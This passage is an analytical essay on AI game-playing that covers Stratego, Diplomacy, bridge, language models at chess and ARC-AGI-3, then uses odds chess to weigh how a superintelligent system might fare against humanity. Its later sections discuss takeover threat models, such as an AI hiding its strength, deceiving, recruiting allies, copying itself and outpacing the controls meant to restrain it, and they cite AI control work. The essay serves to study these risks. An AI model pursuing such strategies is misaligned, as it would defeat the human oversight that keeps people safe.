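| Barrage, without search | Axel Hangg, ranked fourth | 29, 17, 4 | 62% |
| Barrage, without search | Sébastien Crot, ranked third | 36, 12, 2 | 74% |
| Barrage, without search | Niemeijer, ranked first | 26, 21, 3 | 55% |
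| Barrage, with search | Niemeijer | 31, 14, 5 | 67% |

An 85% score corresponds to a lead of about 300 rating points. That lead may indicate a larger difference in skill in Stratego than in chess, since both sides play partly at random and weaker players win more often. Twenty games can't rule out a flaw like KataGo's, which might appear only against a program trained to attack the Stratego program.

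Ataraxos uses one network to arrange its pieces and another to move them. In Stratego, as in StarCraft, self-play can cycle through strategies without making progress. To prevent this, the developers penalised the networks for becoming too predictable. They started with a strong penalty and large changes to the moving network, then reduced both during training.

A third network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples many of these predictions, plays out its candidate moves under each one, and raises the probabilities of the moves that did well. It then picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. Search raised its rating on the developers' scale from 2,095 to 2,218. But when the developers removed a penalty for departing too far from the moving network's choices, the rating fell to 1,733, well below the 2,095 it had without search. Without the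 penalty, search favored moves that beat opponents that played exactly like Ataraxos but failed against others.

Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train, using 16 graphics processors for a week and four processors for another four days. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. Cheaper hardware isn't the only reason for the difference in cost, because DeepNash also needed about 5.5 billion practice games, compared with about 160 million for Ataraxos.

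A similar result followed in Generals.io, an online strategy game that, like StarCraft, hides much of the map and runs in real time. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, though its quick decisions may explain part of the margin.

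### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map. Each turn they negotiate in private, then all give their orders at once, and they are free to break their promises. An attack often needs another player's help, so a player whom nobody trusts will struggle however well they plan.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* why self-play alone fails in this game. A program that practises only with copies of itself can learn habits that work with those copies but make no sense to people. Their earlier self-play program was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but played poorly with several humans even when nobody could talk.

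Their 2022 program, Cicero, started from human games instead. Its planning module predicts what each player will do by balancing human habits against self-interest. In simplified form, each step of the calculation gives an action a a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where τ(a) is how often a human would choose the action, given the board and the conversation, Q(a) is how much it is worth to the player, and λ sets the weight of habit. Suppose people in some position keep a promise 90% of the time, and breaking it is worth one point more. With λ = 1 the formula predicts betrayal 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.2 it predicts 94%. Cicero used a smaller λ for its own final choice than for predicting other people, so it could depart from human habits when they were bad.

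Once Cicero had planned moves for itself and the player it was talking to, it passed them to a language model, which wrote a matching message. For example, if the plan was to enter Bulgaria with an ally's support, the message might ask for that support. Filters then removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. The messages were mostly honest, since they reflected Cicero's plan at the time, though the plan could change later.

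Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who didn't know which player was a program. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

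These results show strong human-level play, but they don't show that Cicero could beat the best Diplomacy players. The league allowed only five minutes for each round of negotiation, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this helped Cicero's occasional contradictions go unnoticed. Longer rounds would have invited more detailed negotiation. Cicero also considered only how a message would affect the current turn's moves, not how it might affect an alliance ten turns later. Its language model was far smaller than today's leading ones, so its limits in 2022 are weak evidence of what a new program could do.

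### Bridge and Hanabi

Bridge is a card game between two partnerships. In the bidding, partners describe their hands to each other through a limited set of bids and settle on a contract, the number of tricks one side promises to win. Then both sides play the cards.

In 2022 NooK, a program from the French start-up NukkAI, beat eight world champions at bridge in a challenge that left out the bidding. According to ZME Science (2022), they played 80 sets of ten deals, all with a fixed contract and robots as opponents. NooK did better in 67 of the sets. Brogan reports in *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* that NooK relied on a form of logic programming whose reasoning people can follow more easily than a neural network's.

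Noam Brown, who helped build Libratus, Pluribus and Cicero, raised two objections in Fortune (2022). NooK had skipped bidding, which Brown considers the hardest part, and it had played against fixed robots instead of people who could adapt. He called bridge "an unsolved challenge for A.I." *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024) reported that no known program had consistently outperformed top human players.

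*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tests newly generated bridge programs against WBridge5, a former computer champion, rather than against people. In one of its five runs, the generated bidding method had no limit on how high to bid. The program kept bidding to win all 13 tricks when it couldn't, and lost some deals by more than 5,000 points.

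In Hanabi, all the players are on the same team. They hold their cards facing outward, so each sees everyone's cards except their own. They must play the cards in the right order using a limited supply of hints. Sokota and colleagues also trained a version of Ataraxos for Hanabi, which averaged 24.65 points out of a possible 25 with two players and 24.86 with three, a new record for programs.

All the players in those games were copies of the program. Copies can share private meanings for hints, so a hint about red cards might mean "play your newest card", and a human partner would misread it. The scores therefore don't show how well Ataraxos would play with people. A better test would pair it with human experts it had never played with and compare those pairs' scores with the scores of two human experts who had never met.

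### Why some games are still open

A shortage of practice games explains only some of the cases. Sokota and colleagues are optimistic only about problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators. Diplomacy's board is easy to simulate, but its conversations are not, and Cicero's developers left them out of self-play because including them would have taken too many resources. They had 40,408 human games with messages to train it on. In bridge and Hanabi, by contrast, a computer can deal millions of hands with very little computation.

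In those two games, as in Diplomacy, success can depend on human conventions that nothing in self-play leads a program to learn. Six-player poker avoids the problem because it offers few opportunities to cooperate. Two bridge programs playing as partners could also avoid it by learning a bidding system together, provided they explained it to their opponents as the rules require. A program with a human partner would have to learn that person's system.

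Lack of effort is also a plausible explanation, especially for bridge and StarCraft. Brown said in 2022 that he wasn't working on bridge, and DeepMind moved on from StarCraft after AlphaStar. In Stratego, the human lead turned out to be poor evidence that machines couldn't handle so much hidden information. DeepNash, a multimillion-dollar project, had losses in 2023, but two years later a small university team spent less than the price of a used car on a program that beat the champion.

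Results in Stratego, Barrage and Generals.io support a narrower, testable version of the claim that machines beat humans at every game. In this version, a small team can now train a program to beat the best humans at any two-player game that has a fast simulator. These three games may be a favourable sample, because researchers are more likely to publish a victory over a champion than a failed attempt. A few failures by well-equipped teams would be evidence against the claim, but the lack of a winning program for a game would not be if nobody had tried to build one.

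## Whether skill at games carries over to general intelligence

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence and would be as temperamental as a person. If you asked it for a game, it might say it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, reread this passage after Deep Blue's 1996 match against Kasparov and concluded that events had disproved it. Deep Blue chose extraordinary moves, but it could not have answered whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Davis still thought Hofstadter had a deeper point. Kasparov won that match because he could step outside the game, assess what kind of player he was facing and target its weaknesses.

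Kasparov lost the rematch a year later, so this ability didn't help him for long. It still has some value in Go, as Pelrine's wins against KataGo show.

For years Hofstadter saw little of interest in chess programs. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes him: "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He didn't think its play explained how Kasparov sees a chessboard. By 2023 he had changed his mind about AI. In an interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he recalls thinking that computers were hundreds of years from coming anywhere near a human mind. Then Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Go programs beat top players, and other programs learned to translate, answer difficult questions and write poetry. He called the prospect of machines eclipsing people terrifying, and couldn't say whether it was five years away or 20.

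His change of mind doesn't support the 1979 prediction. He was reacting to a series of achievements and talked mostly about language models, so the interview gives little reason to infer general intelligence from skill at chess alone.

### Chollet's argument

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that researchers who expected skill at chess to carry over to general intelligence had the inference backwards. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities that chess involves, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. People use these abilities to play chess, and can also use them to learn many other things. Researchers assumed that a champion program would need the same abilities, but a program could take shortcuts that bypass them.

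We can usually infer that a person who is good at chess is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have learned it with abilities that would also have worked on other subjects. A program may have got its skill some other way. Chollet uses this difference to answer the complaint that critics change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine succeeds. He argues that people who say Deep Blue wasn't intelligent are being consistent, because the intelligence was that of the engineers who built it, and they could have solved many other problems.

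According to Chollet, developers can give a program skill without intelligence by building in knowledge of the task, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying unlimited practice. He gives the example of a program that only stores situations with good responses and, in a new situation, repeats the response to the most similar one. With enough stored examples, this program could master any video game, but it would have almost no ability to cope with anything unlike those examples. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were closer to this lookup table than their developers admitted. He pointed to OpenAI Five, which had 45,000 years' worth of practice at Dota 2 but could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

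He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

w × G / (P + E)

to the total. Here w is the value of the skill the system reaches, and G is the generalisation difficulty, which measures how much a good solution requires beyond what already worked in training. P is the relevant knowledge that the system started with, and E is the relevant information that it gained from experience. If the test closely resembles the training, G is near zero and the task contributes almost nothing, however well the system performs. Chollet measures G, P and E by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do the job, which nobody can calculate exactly, so the formula clarifies what to look for but can't produce a score for AlphaZero.

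A person who played ten games of chess a day for 50 years would play about 180,000 games. AlphaZero trained on 44 million, roughly 240 times as many.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates AlphaZero's inefficiency. The program finished far stronger than any person, and it would have needed fewer games to reach a human level. People also learn from books and teachers, and they come to chess with years of experience planning and dealing with opponents. E counts useful information, and the last million practice games probably added very little. The ratio of 240 may also shrink. Joshi suggests that search-contempt, the search method used in odds chess, could train a program from scratch with hundreds of thousands of games, because it produces more instructive positions. Nobody has shown this yet, but if it works, a chess program could learn from about as many games as a very dedicated human does,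 though it would still learn only chess.

Machines can overtake people despite learning less efficiently if computers can simulate the task well, as they can with games. A company that can simulate 44 million attempts at a task doesn't care that a human would need only a few thousand. Efficiency matters more when every attempt takes months or an error can't be undone, as in running a company or fighting a war. If the question is read as a forecast, those are the contests that matter most, and a system that needs millions of attempts to learn them would be at a serious disadvantage.

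### What transferred from AlphaZero

AlphaZero's learning method worked in several games, but each network it produced could play only one. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network couldn't play Go because it could only choose among chess moves.

MuZero extended the method. AlphaZero's developers had given it the rules, which its search used to work out the position after each possible move. MuZero instead learned to predict the effects of its actions that mattered for winning, and searched through those predictions. This let DeepMind apply it to Atari video games without giving the search their rules, but DeepMind still trained a new network for each game.

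Sutton's supporters can say that the method is what matters. If it works on one problem after another, it makes little difference that a chess program can only play chess, since engineers can train another network for the next problem. The method behind AlphaZero has found uses outside board games since 2019, when Chollet could still object that he knew of none for AlphaGo or AlphaZero. In 2022 DeepMind introduced AlphaTensor, which used a version of AlphaZero to search for faster ways of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). DeepMind turned the problem into a one-player game in which each move stood for one multiplication and the aim was to finish in as few moves as possible. For 4-by-4 matrices in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, the program found a method with 47 multiplications, two fewer than the previous best. In 2023 AlphaDev found faster routines for sorting short lists.

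AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to mathematical proofs, with software checking whether each step was valid. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. They had advantages that no contestant gets, since people first translated the problems into a formal language and the programs took up to three days on some of them.

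In each case, a computer could check an attempt automatically and with very little computation. The method is limited to problems that allow such checks, but these include much of mathematics and programming. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM CHESS* that reinforcement learning has also made language models better at reasoning. The success of these methods outside games is the best evidence that the game programs were a preview of something more general. It doesn't count against Chollet's view of the trained programs themselves, since people still had to choose each problem and turn it into a game.

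A Princeton project shows how far a trained chess network's skill can be reused. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a small language model to a trained Leela network and taught it to read the network's internal signals. They then trained the resulting model, QUEEN, with a loop modelled on AlphaZero's. QUEEN explained a position, proposed three moves, and explained the positions those moves led to. Another language model combined these explanations into a better one for the original position, and QUEEN trained on the results. After seven rounds, its estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697. In an early test without the Leela network, the rating was 514, the same figure the researchers gave a model that lost every game.

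So the Leela network's knowledge carried over from choosing chess moves to explaining them, but only partly. Although QUEEN's rating was more than 600 points higher than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, QUEEN scored only 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts, compared with 3.61 for Sol. Sol gave the scores and may have favoured its own style. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest using their approach in robotics, but that would require a different expert network, and they don't claim that Leela's knowledge of chess would help.

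### Language models at chess

General systems also show the reverse of what Hofstadter predicted. Language models can discuss poetry and attempt any game described in words, but they play chess much worse than programs that can only play chess.

Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play 32 games against eight chess engines of different strengths. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an estimated 2201 on the Lichess blitz scale and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on that scale, so the Elo formula predicts that Gemini would score between four and five points in 100 games against such a player. Sol was about as strong as Stockfish limited to examining 100 positions per move. Stockfish was rated 2838 when limited to 3,000, a tiny fraction of its normal search.

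A public leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, covers newer models. They play against engines and each other. Each model receives the position and the moves so far, but can't consult an engine. A model that attempts an illegal move gets one more try, and loses the game if it attempts a second. The table shows the highest-rated setting for some of the models.

| Player | Released | Rating | 95% range | Games | Legal at first attempt |
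|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
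| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 523 | 414–631 | 47 | 98.0% |
| Program that moves at random | – | 400 | fixed | 2,003 | 100% |

The leaderboard converts the top rating to about 2130 on the FIDE scale and GPT-6 Astra's to about 1760. The best language models therefore play like good club players, and none is near grandmaster level. These are rough figures from very few games, all against programs. A person who played a model repeatedly might find weaknesses that these games didn't expose.

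Illegal moves have become rare but still occur. A model that plays legal moves 99.5% of the time will attempt at least one illegal move in nearly a fifth of its 40-move games, which would be very unusual for a human of similar playing strength.

Chess strength is a poor guide to how capable a language model is overall. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, released in 2023, is far less capable in general than GPT-5.5 but is rated more than 1,100 points higher at chess, perhaps because its training included many more records of chess games.

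Ratings also depend heavily on how a model is tested. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, has at least three very different ratings. Kolasani and colleagues estimated it at 758 when it used little reasoning, even though it could request a picture of the board and a list of legal moves. The leaderboard puts it at 1334. Chessdom reports an estimate of 1686 from Kaggle Game Arena, an August 2025 contest in which models received only text and had no tools or help with which moves were legal. The three tests used different rating scales and may have allowed different amounts of reasoning, so the gaps don't measure the effect of the tools. But Kolasani and colleagues found that changing the prompt alone could greatly affect a model's play, which could help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol is rated almost 500 points higher in the Princeton test than on the leaderboard.

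Progress has still been fast. In *LLM CHESS*, language models without special training in reasoning won an average of 0.7% of their games against an opponent that moved at random. They lost 72% of their games by failing to follow the instructions, for example by repeatedly choosing invalid moves.

Training on chess removes most of the gap. A language model described in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reached an estimated rating of 2630 after training on chess games, so the basic design of language models doesn't prevent strong play. But a model trained this way is a narrow program again. A general model allowed to run Stockfish would also beat every human, but this would show only that it could operate a chess engine.

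General systems are already much broader than AlphaZero. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes tests of such models at chess, poker and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden enemies through conversation. No version of AlphaZero could play Werewolf, because none can converse. In January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf, but this ranking only compares models with one another, so it doesn't show how they would do against good human players.

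### Unfamiliar games

Chollet's definition calls for a different kind of test, with tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. His own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. According to *PotARCin* (2026), AI systems have nearly solved the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1.

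A high score doesn't necessarily show efficient learning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency after accounting for their costs. *PotARCin* examines whether a system that solves a puzzle has learned a rule it can also use in closely related tasks.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Players have to discover what their actions do and how to win. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best AI score at release was 0.50%. At that point, it was reasonable to say that general systems could barely learn a new game.

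By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16%. On 3 September, the foundation reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The human lead had looked overwhelming in March but was moderate less than six months later.

These scores don't follow chess strength. In the first version of the foundation's paper, the best score was only 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest language models at chess. GPT-6 Astra is probably somewhat weaker at chess but did far better at the unfamiliar games. Two models can't establish a general pattern, but the comparison supports Chollet's view that skill at a known game is different from the ability to learn a new one.

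On the same day, the foundation also published a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra using a different harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and sends back its moves. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models. The other harness used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model can consult as it decides what to do. A long game produces a lot of text, and a model that loses track of its earlier discoveries may have to make them again.

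So the software around the model made the difference between a clear human lead and a nearly perfect score. As with AlphaStar's camera and action limits, we have to decide which conditions make the comparison meaningful. OpenAI has a reasonable case for the higher figure, because people remember what they tried five minutes ago, and a model with poor access to its own discoveries is playing under something like a handicap. To learn what the complete system can do, testers should also run it with the memory features its users will have.

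The standard harness is better for comparing models because one company's better software can't cause a difference in scores. It also guards against the problem that Chollet described in 2019. Engineers who write a harness can build their own understanding of the games into it, which in his formula would raise P, the knowledge the system started with. General-purpose memory features would add little to P, while features designed around this test might add a lot. It isn't clear from the scores which kind OpenAI's harness is closer to. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure and says it isn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence.

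Even the standard score may partly reflect practice. Developers don't see the games used for the official score, but they know what kind of games to expect and can build thousands of similar ones for training. Chollet made this objection to earlier tests that used new levels of a known video game, because a program could do well on them without being able to handle a substantially different task. A better test would run GPT-6 Astra, with the same memory features, on games in a format that nobody at OpenAI had seen. If it still scored close to 99.9%, it would be hard to argue that the skill came from practice or from software designed for the test.

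## What chess handicaps say about a contest between humans and a superintelligent system

Miles's comparison of humanity to an amateur facing a chess grandmaster contains an argument in three steps:

1. A far stronger player will beat you, even though you can't say which moves will do it.
2. A superintelligent system would be a far stronger player than humanity.
3. So people would lose a conflict with it, even though nobody can say how.

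Results on even terms strongly support the first step, but a grandmaster who starts with only a king and pawns will lose to almost anyone who knows the rules. The conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that the system's lead in skill would outweigh any head start people had in weapons, money or control of the electricity supply. Odds chess is one way to examine that premise.

Miles defends the second step in a podcast interview, Shapira's *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*. He argues that humans are probably close to the lowest intelligence that can produce a technological civilization. Culture changes much faster than genes, so if a less intelligent ancestor could have built one, it would have done so before evolving greater intelligence. This is a good reason to expect that intelligence can go far beyond ours, but it doesn't tell us how much power the extra intelligence would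 bring. Miles expects very capable systems with goals to achieve their goals, though he calls the danger "very escapable" because people can still act before anyone builds such systems.

### titotal's games against Stockfish

titotal estimated their own strength at about 1100 on the FIDE scale and Stockfish 14's at 3549, a gap of 2,449 points. The Elo formula gives titotal an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(2449/400)) ≈ 1 / 1,330,000

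or about one point in 1.3 million games. titotal thinks the real chance of winning was much lower, roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code.

titotal then removed pieces from Stockfish's side and played it at the highest level Lichess offers, where it thinks for one second a move. The last column of the table shows the rating that would predict the same score on even terms.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Usual value in points | Games | titotal's win rate | Equivalent rating |
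|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | A few | 0% | – |
| Rook | 5 | About 50 | About 2% | 2870 |
| Two bishops | 6 | 4 | 50% | 3550 |
| Queen | 9 | 10 | About 90% | 3930 |

titotal won at queen odds by avoiding big mistakes and trading pieces whenever possible. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the 30% lead in material that an extra queen gives grows to 50% (27 points against 18), and the engine has fewer pieces left for setting traps. Giving Stockfish more time to think didn't change the outcome.

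Titotal found rook odds much harder than two-bishop odds, although a rook is usually valued at only one point less than two bishops. A rook starts in the corner and often does little until late in the game, so titotal faced Stockfish on nearly equal terms in the opening. By the time the extra rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the lead. Four games at two-bishop odds are too few for a reliable percentage, but the difference from the results of about 50 games at rook odds is probably real. An army could similarly contribute little at first if most of a conflict took place inside computer networks before anyone had a target to attack.

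### Whether Stockfish was a suitable opponent

Many readers objected that Stockfish isn't designed to play from behind. titotal had partly anticipated this, suggesting that a grandmaster might do better than the engine at rook odds by choosing positions an amateur would find difficult.

According to commenters on titotal's post, the grandmasters Aman Hambleton and Nakamura reached Chess.com ratings of 2100 and 2500 while giving up their queens early in every game. These results overstate what they could do at full queen odds, because Hambleton got a pawn for his queen and usually exposed his opponent's king, and fast games helped both men. Still, both would lose badly to Stockfish on even terms, yet they competed successfully without a queen against players far stronger than titotal.

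Leela is stronger evidence for the objection because its developers trained it for odds games. Giving queen odds in blitz, it breaks even against people rated about 2550 on Lichess, where titotal's blitz rating was 1200. The Elo formula would give titotal about one point in 2,400 games. The formula is unreliable across such a wide gap, and slower games would help titotal, but a 90% win rate looks out of reach. Kaufman reports in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that the record score in bullet chess (about a minute a side) was almost 35% among people who had played at least ten games with Leela as White, and that an international master held it.

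The engines also differ at rook odds. A commenter rated about 2100 on Lichess beat Stockfish 16 on the first try with an extra rook, but Kaufman reports that Nakamura lost his match against Leela at the same odds.

titotal's general claim survives, because Leela also loses if it starts with few enough pieces. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a blog post, collects public games at 14 handicaps, from two missing knights to a missing queen and two rooks. One reader, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, beat Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The same reader had given up at queen odds after several losses.

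The blog post says the data probably exaggerate Leela's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who lose keep trying. Players also copy Leela's fast pace and so play worse than usual. A reader added that people may resign early because the games are unrated. The post guesses that these effects inflate Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points, which is small compared with the difference between Leela and Stockfish at queen odds.

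Chess handicaps show that extra resources can make up for a lack of skill, and that the amount needed depends on what the stronger side has trained for. Stockfish and Leela are both far better than any human on even terms. With an extra queen, a casual player can beat Stockfish, but many masters still lose to Leela.

A superintelligent system would probably be more like Leela than Stockfish in this respect. One commenter compares Stockfish to an AI that doesn't send a dangerous design to a laboratory because it assumes the staff are as clever as it is and would see the danger. A system trained on human writing would have learned that people often miss such dangers.

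But Leela also had hundreds of thousands of practice games against imitations of human players, and losing them had no consequences. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares odds chess with AI control, the attempt to restrict and monitor AI systems so that they can't do serious harm even if they try. It quotes an essay on control that lists lack of practice among an AI's handicaps. Testers can try many attacks, but an AI caught attempting one is likely to face tighter restrictions. It might rehearse in simulation, but simulating how governments and companies would react is far harder than simulating a chess game.

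### Whether people could use their advantage

A head start is worth more to a skilled player. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates how much weaker a player can be and still break even with an extra knight. His estimates are for untimed but fairly quick games between people.

| Player giving up the knight | Player receiving it | Value of the knight in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
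| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

Kaufman estimates that a knight handicap is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Weak players often lose pieces by accident, so they don't keep the advantage of an extra one for long. According to titotal, this is why their father could beat them without a queen when titotal was a child, but Stockfish can't now.

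Given these estimates, titotal's results are odd. A 90% score against an opponent rated 2,449 points higher implies that the extra queen was worth about 2,800 points, but Kaufman's figures suggest that a knight is worth only two or three hundred to a player at titotal's level. Even if a queen is worth three or four times as much as a knight, most of the difference remains. Most likely, Stockfish without its queen plays far below its normal strength against amateurs, as the critics said.

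The value of humanity's resources depends partly on how well people would use them. One commenter on titotal's post thinks humans are about as good at dealing with the real world as a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and keeps forgetting half the rules. Another doubts that humanity would act as one player, since a clever system could exploit individual people and groups.

People might not need to play well if they had a simple way to win, such as cutting off a data centre's electricity. A dull method worked for titotal at queen odds. But simple advantages can be hard to use against an opponent that can predict how people go wrong. In the queen-for-a-knight challenge of 2026, Leela often closed the position so that the human couldn't see how to make progress without giving material back. Leela Chess Zero reports that players also often failed to win endgames while still about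 a piece ahead.

Those players found it fairly easy to draw, which would be encouraging if people only had to avoid defeat. But a draw ends a chess game, while a stand-off with an AI system would give the system time to improve its position.

### Hiding, recruiting and choosing when to fight

A chess game begins with both players at the board, and neither can hide pieces or persuade the opponent's pieces to change sides. Outside chess, a clever side with few resources can look for allies, deceive its opponent and gather strength in secret. Commenters on titotal's post argue that a system that openly fought all of humanity from a weak position would choose a worse strategy than a human would in its place. This is a serious problem for titotal's comparison, which relies on people catching the system early.

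In his main scenario, described in the interview with Shapira, Miles has companies letting AI systems do more and more of their own research, with people supervising work they no longer understand. A faster kind of system then replaces the current one, and the methods that kept the old one under control stop working. In that case people would hand over much of their advantage without an open fight, before they knew they were in a contest.

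Another difference is that chess players take turns, so a machine that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait. Outside chess, it could act many times before people responded. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay that expects humanity to win, responds with a thought experiment in which a superintelligent StarCraft player thinks 100 times faster than a human. Its workers still gather resources at the normal speed, so the essay predicts that a great human player with a 30-second head start would win consistently.

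That seems plausible for building factories and weapons, which take time however quickly someone plans them. It is less convincing for breaking into computers or persuading people, where thinking is more of the work. The 30-second figure is also a guess, and the essay doesn't report any games played that way.

The essay then describes an imaginary game called Conquer the World, in which a single agent, starting with only what it was born with, has to defeat every nation on Earth. It argues that no strategy can win consistently, because the world is chaotic and even a superintelligent agent couldn't predict next week's weather. A reader answers that a plan doesn't need a weather forecast if it works in any weather, and mentions Alexander and Genghis Khan, who came closest to succeeding but began with large resources. Their example supports the essay's view that the starting position matters.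 But a computer program could copy itself or work for human backers, so it might not remain a lone agent for long.

titotal suggests that people could also use a less intelligent AI to defeat a much more intelligent one that had escaped human control, and that this might work if they gave the weaker AI enough resources. This would narrow the gap in skill as well as use people's advantage in resources. It depends on keeping the weaker AI under human control, which people would already have failed to do with the stronger one.

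### Physical limits and human knowledge

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* (ANI means artificial narrow intelligence) bases its argument on how little AlphaZero changed human chess. DeepMind researchers found that AlphaZero's network calculated many things that people also consider, such as the balance of material, and many others that the researchers couldn't interpret. Experts could usually understand its moves, at least after playing out a few variations. The main lessons for human players were to push the pawn on the king's edge of the board a little more often and to worry less about sacrificing pawns. The accuracy of play in world championship games did not jump suddenly in the 2000s or 2010s, when engines became much stronger than people.

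The essay predicts that physical limits, such as the need for energy and the maximum efficiency of engines, will restrain more general systems. A superintelligent system asked to make more paperclips would probably recommend good equipment, cheap metal and factories near energy sources, as a human adviser would.

This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence can do anything. But it gives little reason to think humans would win a conflict, because familiar ideas were enough to make AlphaZero unbeatable by people on even terms. A system could defeat us with methods we recognise if it used them much better than we did.

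A commenter on the essay points out that Go changed more than chess did. The strongest programs play openings that people thought were bad in 2015, such as very early invasions of the corner, and human players have adopted them. Another commenter argues that AlphaZero found no radical shortcut because chess doesn't contain one, whereas in the real world living cells already build things molecule by molecule in ways our factories can't. Knowing that physical limits exist doesn't tell us how close our technology is to them.

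Yudkowsky replied that a more complicated and less well-understood domain puts the weaker mind at a greater disadvantage. He gave the example of modern Russia, which could easily conquer the Earth of the 11th century with tanks. He places chess much closer to tic-tac-toe than to such a conflict. Another participant thought it at least as likely that extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains in a complicated world. The Intrinsic Perspective similarly claims that in strategy games, chaos makes prediction harder and numbers count for more.

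The participant also objected that Yudkowsky's Russia arrives with its whole economy. If 200 people arrived in the 11th century with modern knowledge but no equipment, they would be much less certain to win. This comparison is better because it separates skill from resources. But the 200 would become more dangerous the longer everyone else left them alone, because they could use their knowledge to build the equipment they lacked.

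Chess can't settle this disagreement. It shows that enough skill can make up for fewer resources, and enough resources for less skill, but we can't use it to work out how large an army is equivalent to an extra queen, or how much political skill is equivalent to a lead of 1,000 rating points.

### Strategy games with unequal forces

Strategy games would be a better test because they can include hidden forces, production and battles over territory. Several of titotal's readers suggested StarCraft, and a reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* asked for odds programs for games such as StarCraft, Advance Wars and the board game Catan.

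One of titotal's readers notes that computer opponents in commercial strategy games often get large extra resources at the harder settings, and that human players reliably beat them anyway. The players are cleverer than the computer in those games, and they overcome a disadvantage that would seem decisive. But they can also replay a level until they find a weakness in an opponent that never learns.

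Researchers have run a few small experiments. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) tested a wargame in which one side had two infantry units and the other had one, protected by a line of mountains. Against an opponent that moved at random, the trained program won every game when it had two units, but never more than 35% of games when it had one.

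The result suggests that a two-to-one advantage can be very hard to overcome in a tiny game with few possible plans. It may also reflect poor training. The weaker side rarely reached positions it could win, so the program had few chances to learn how to win them.

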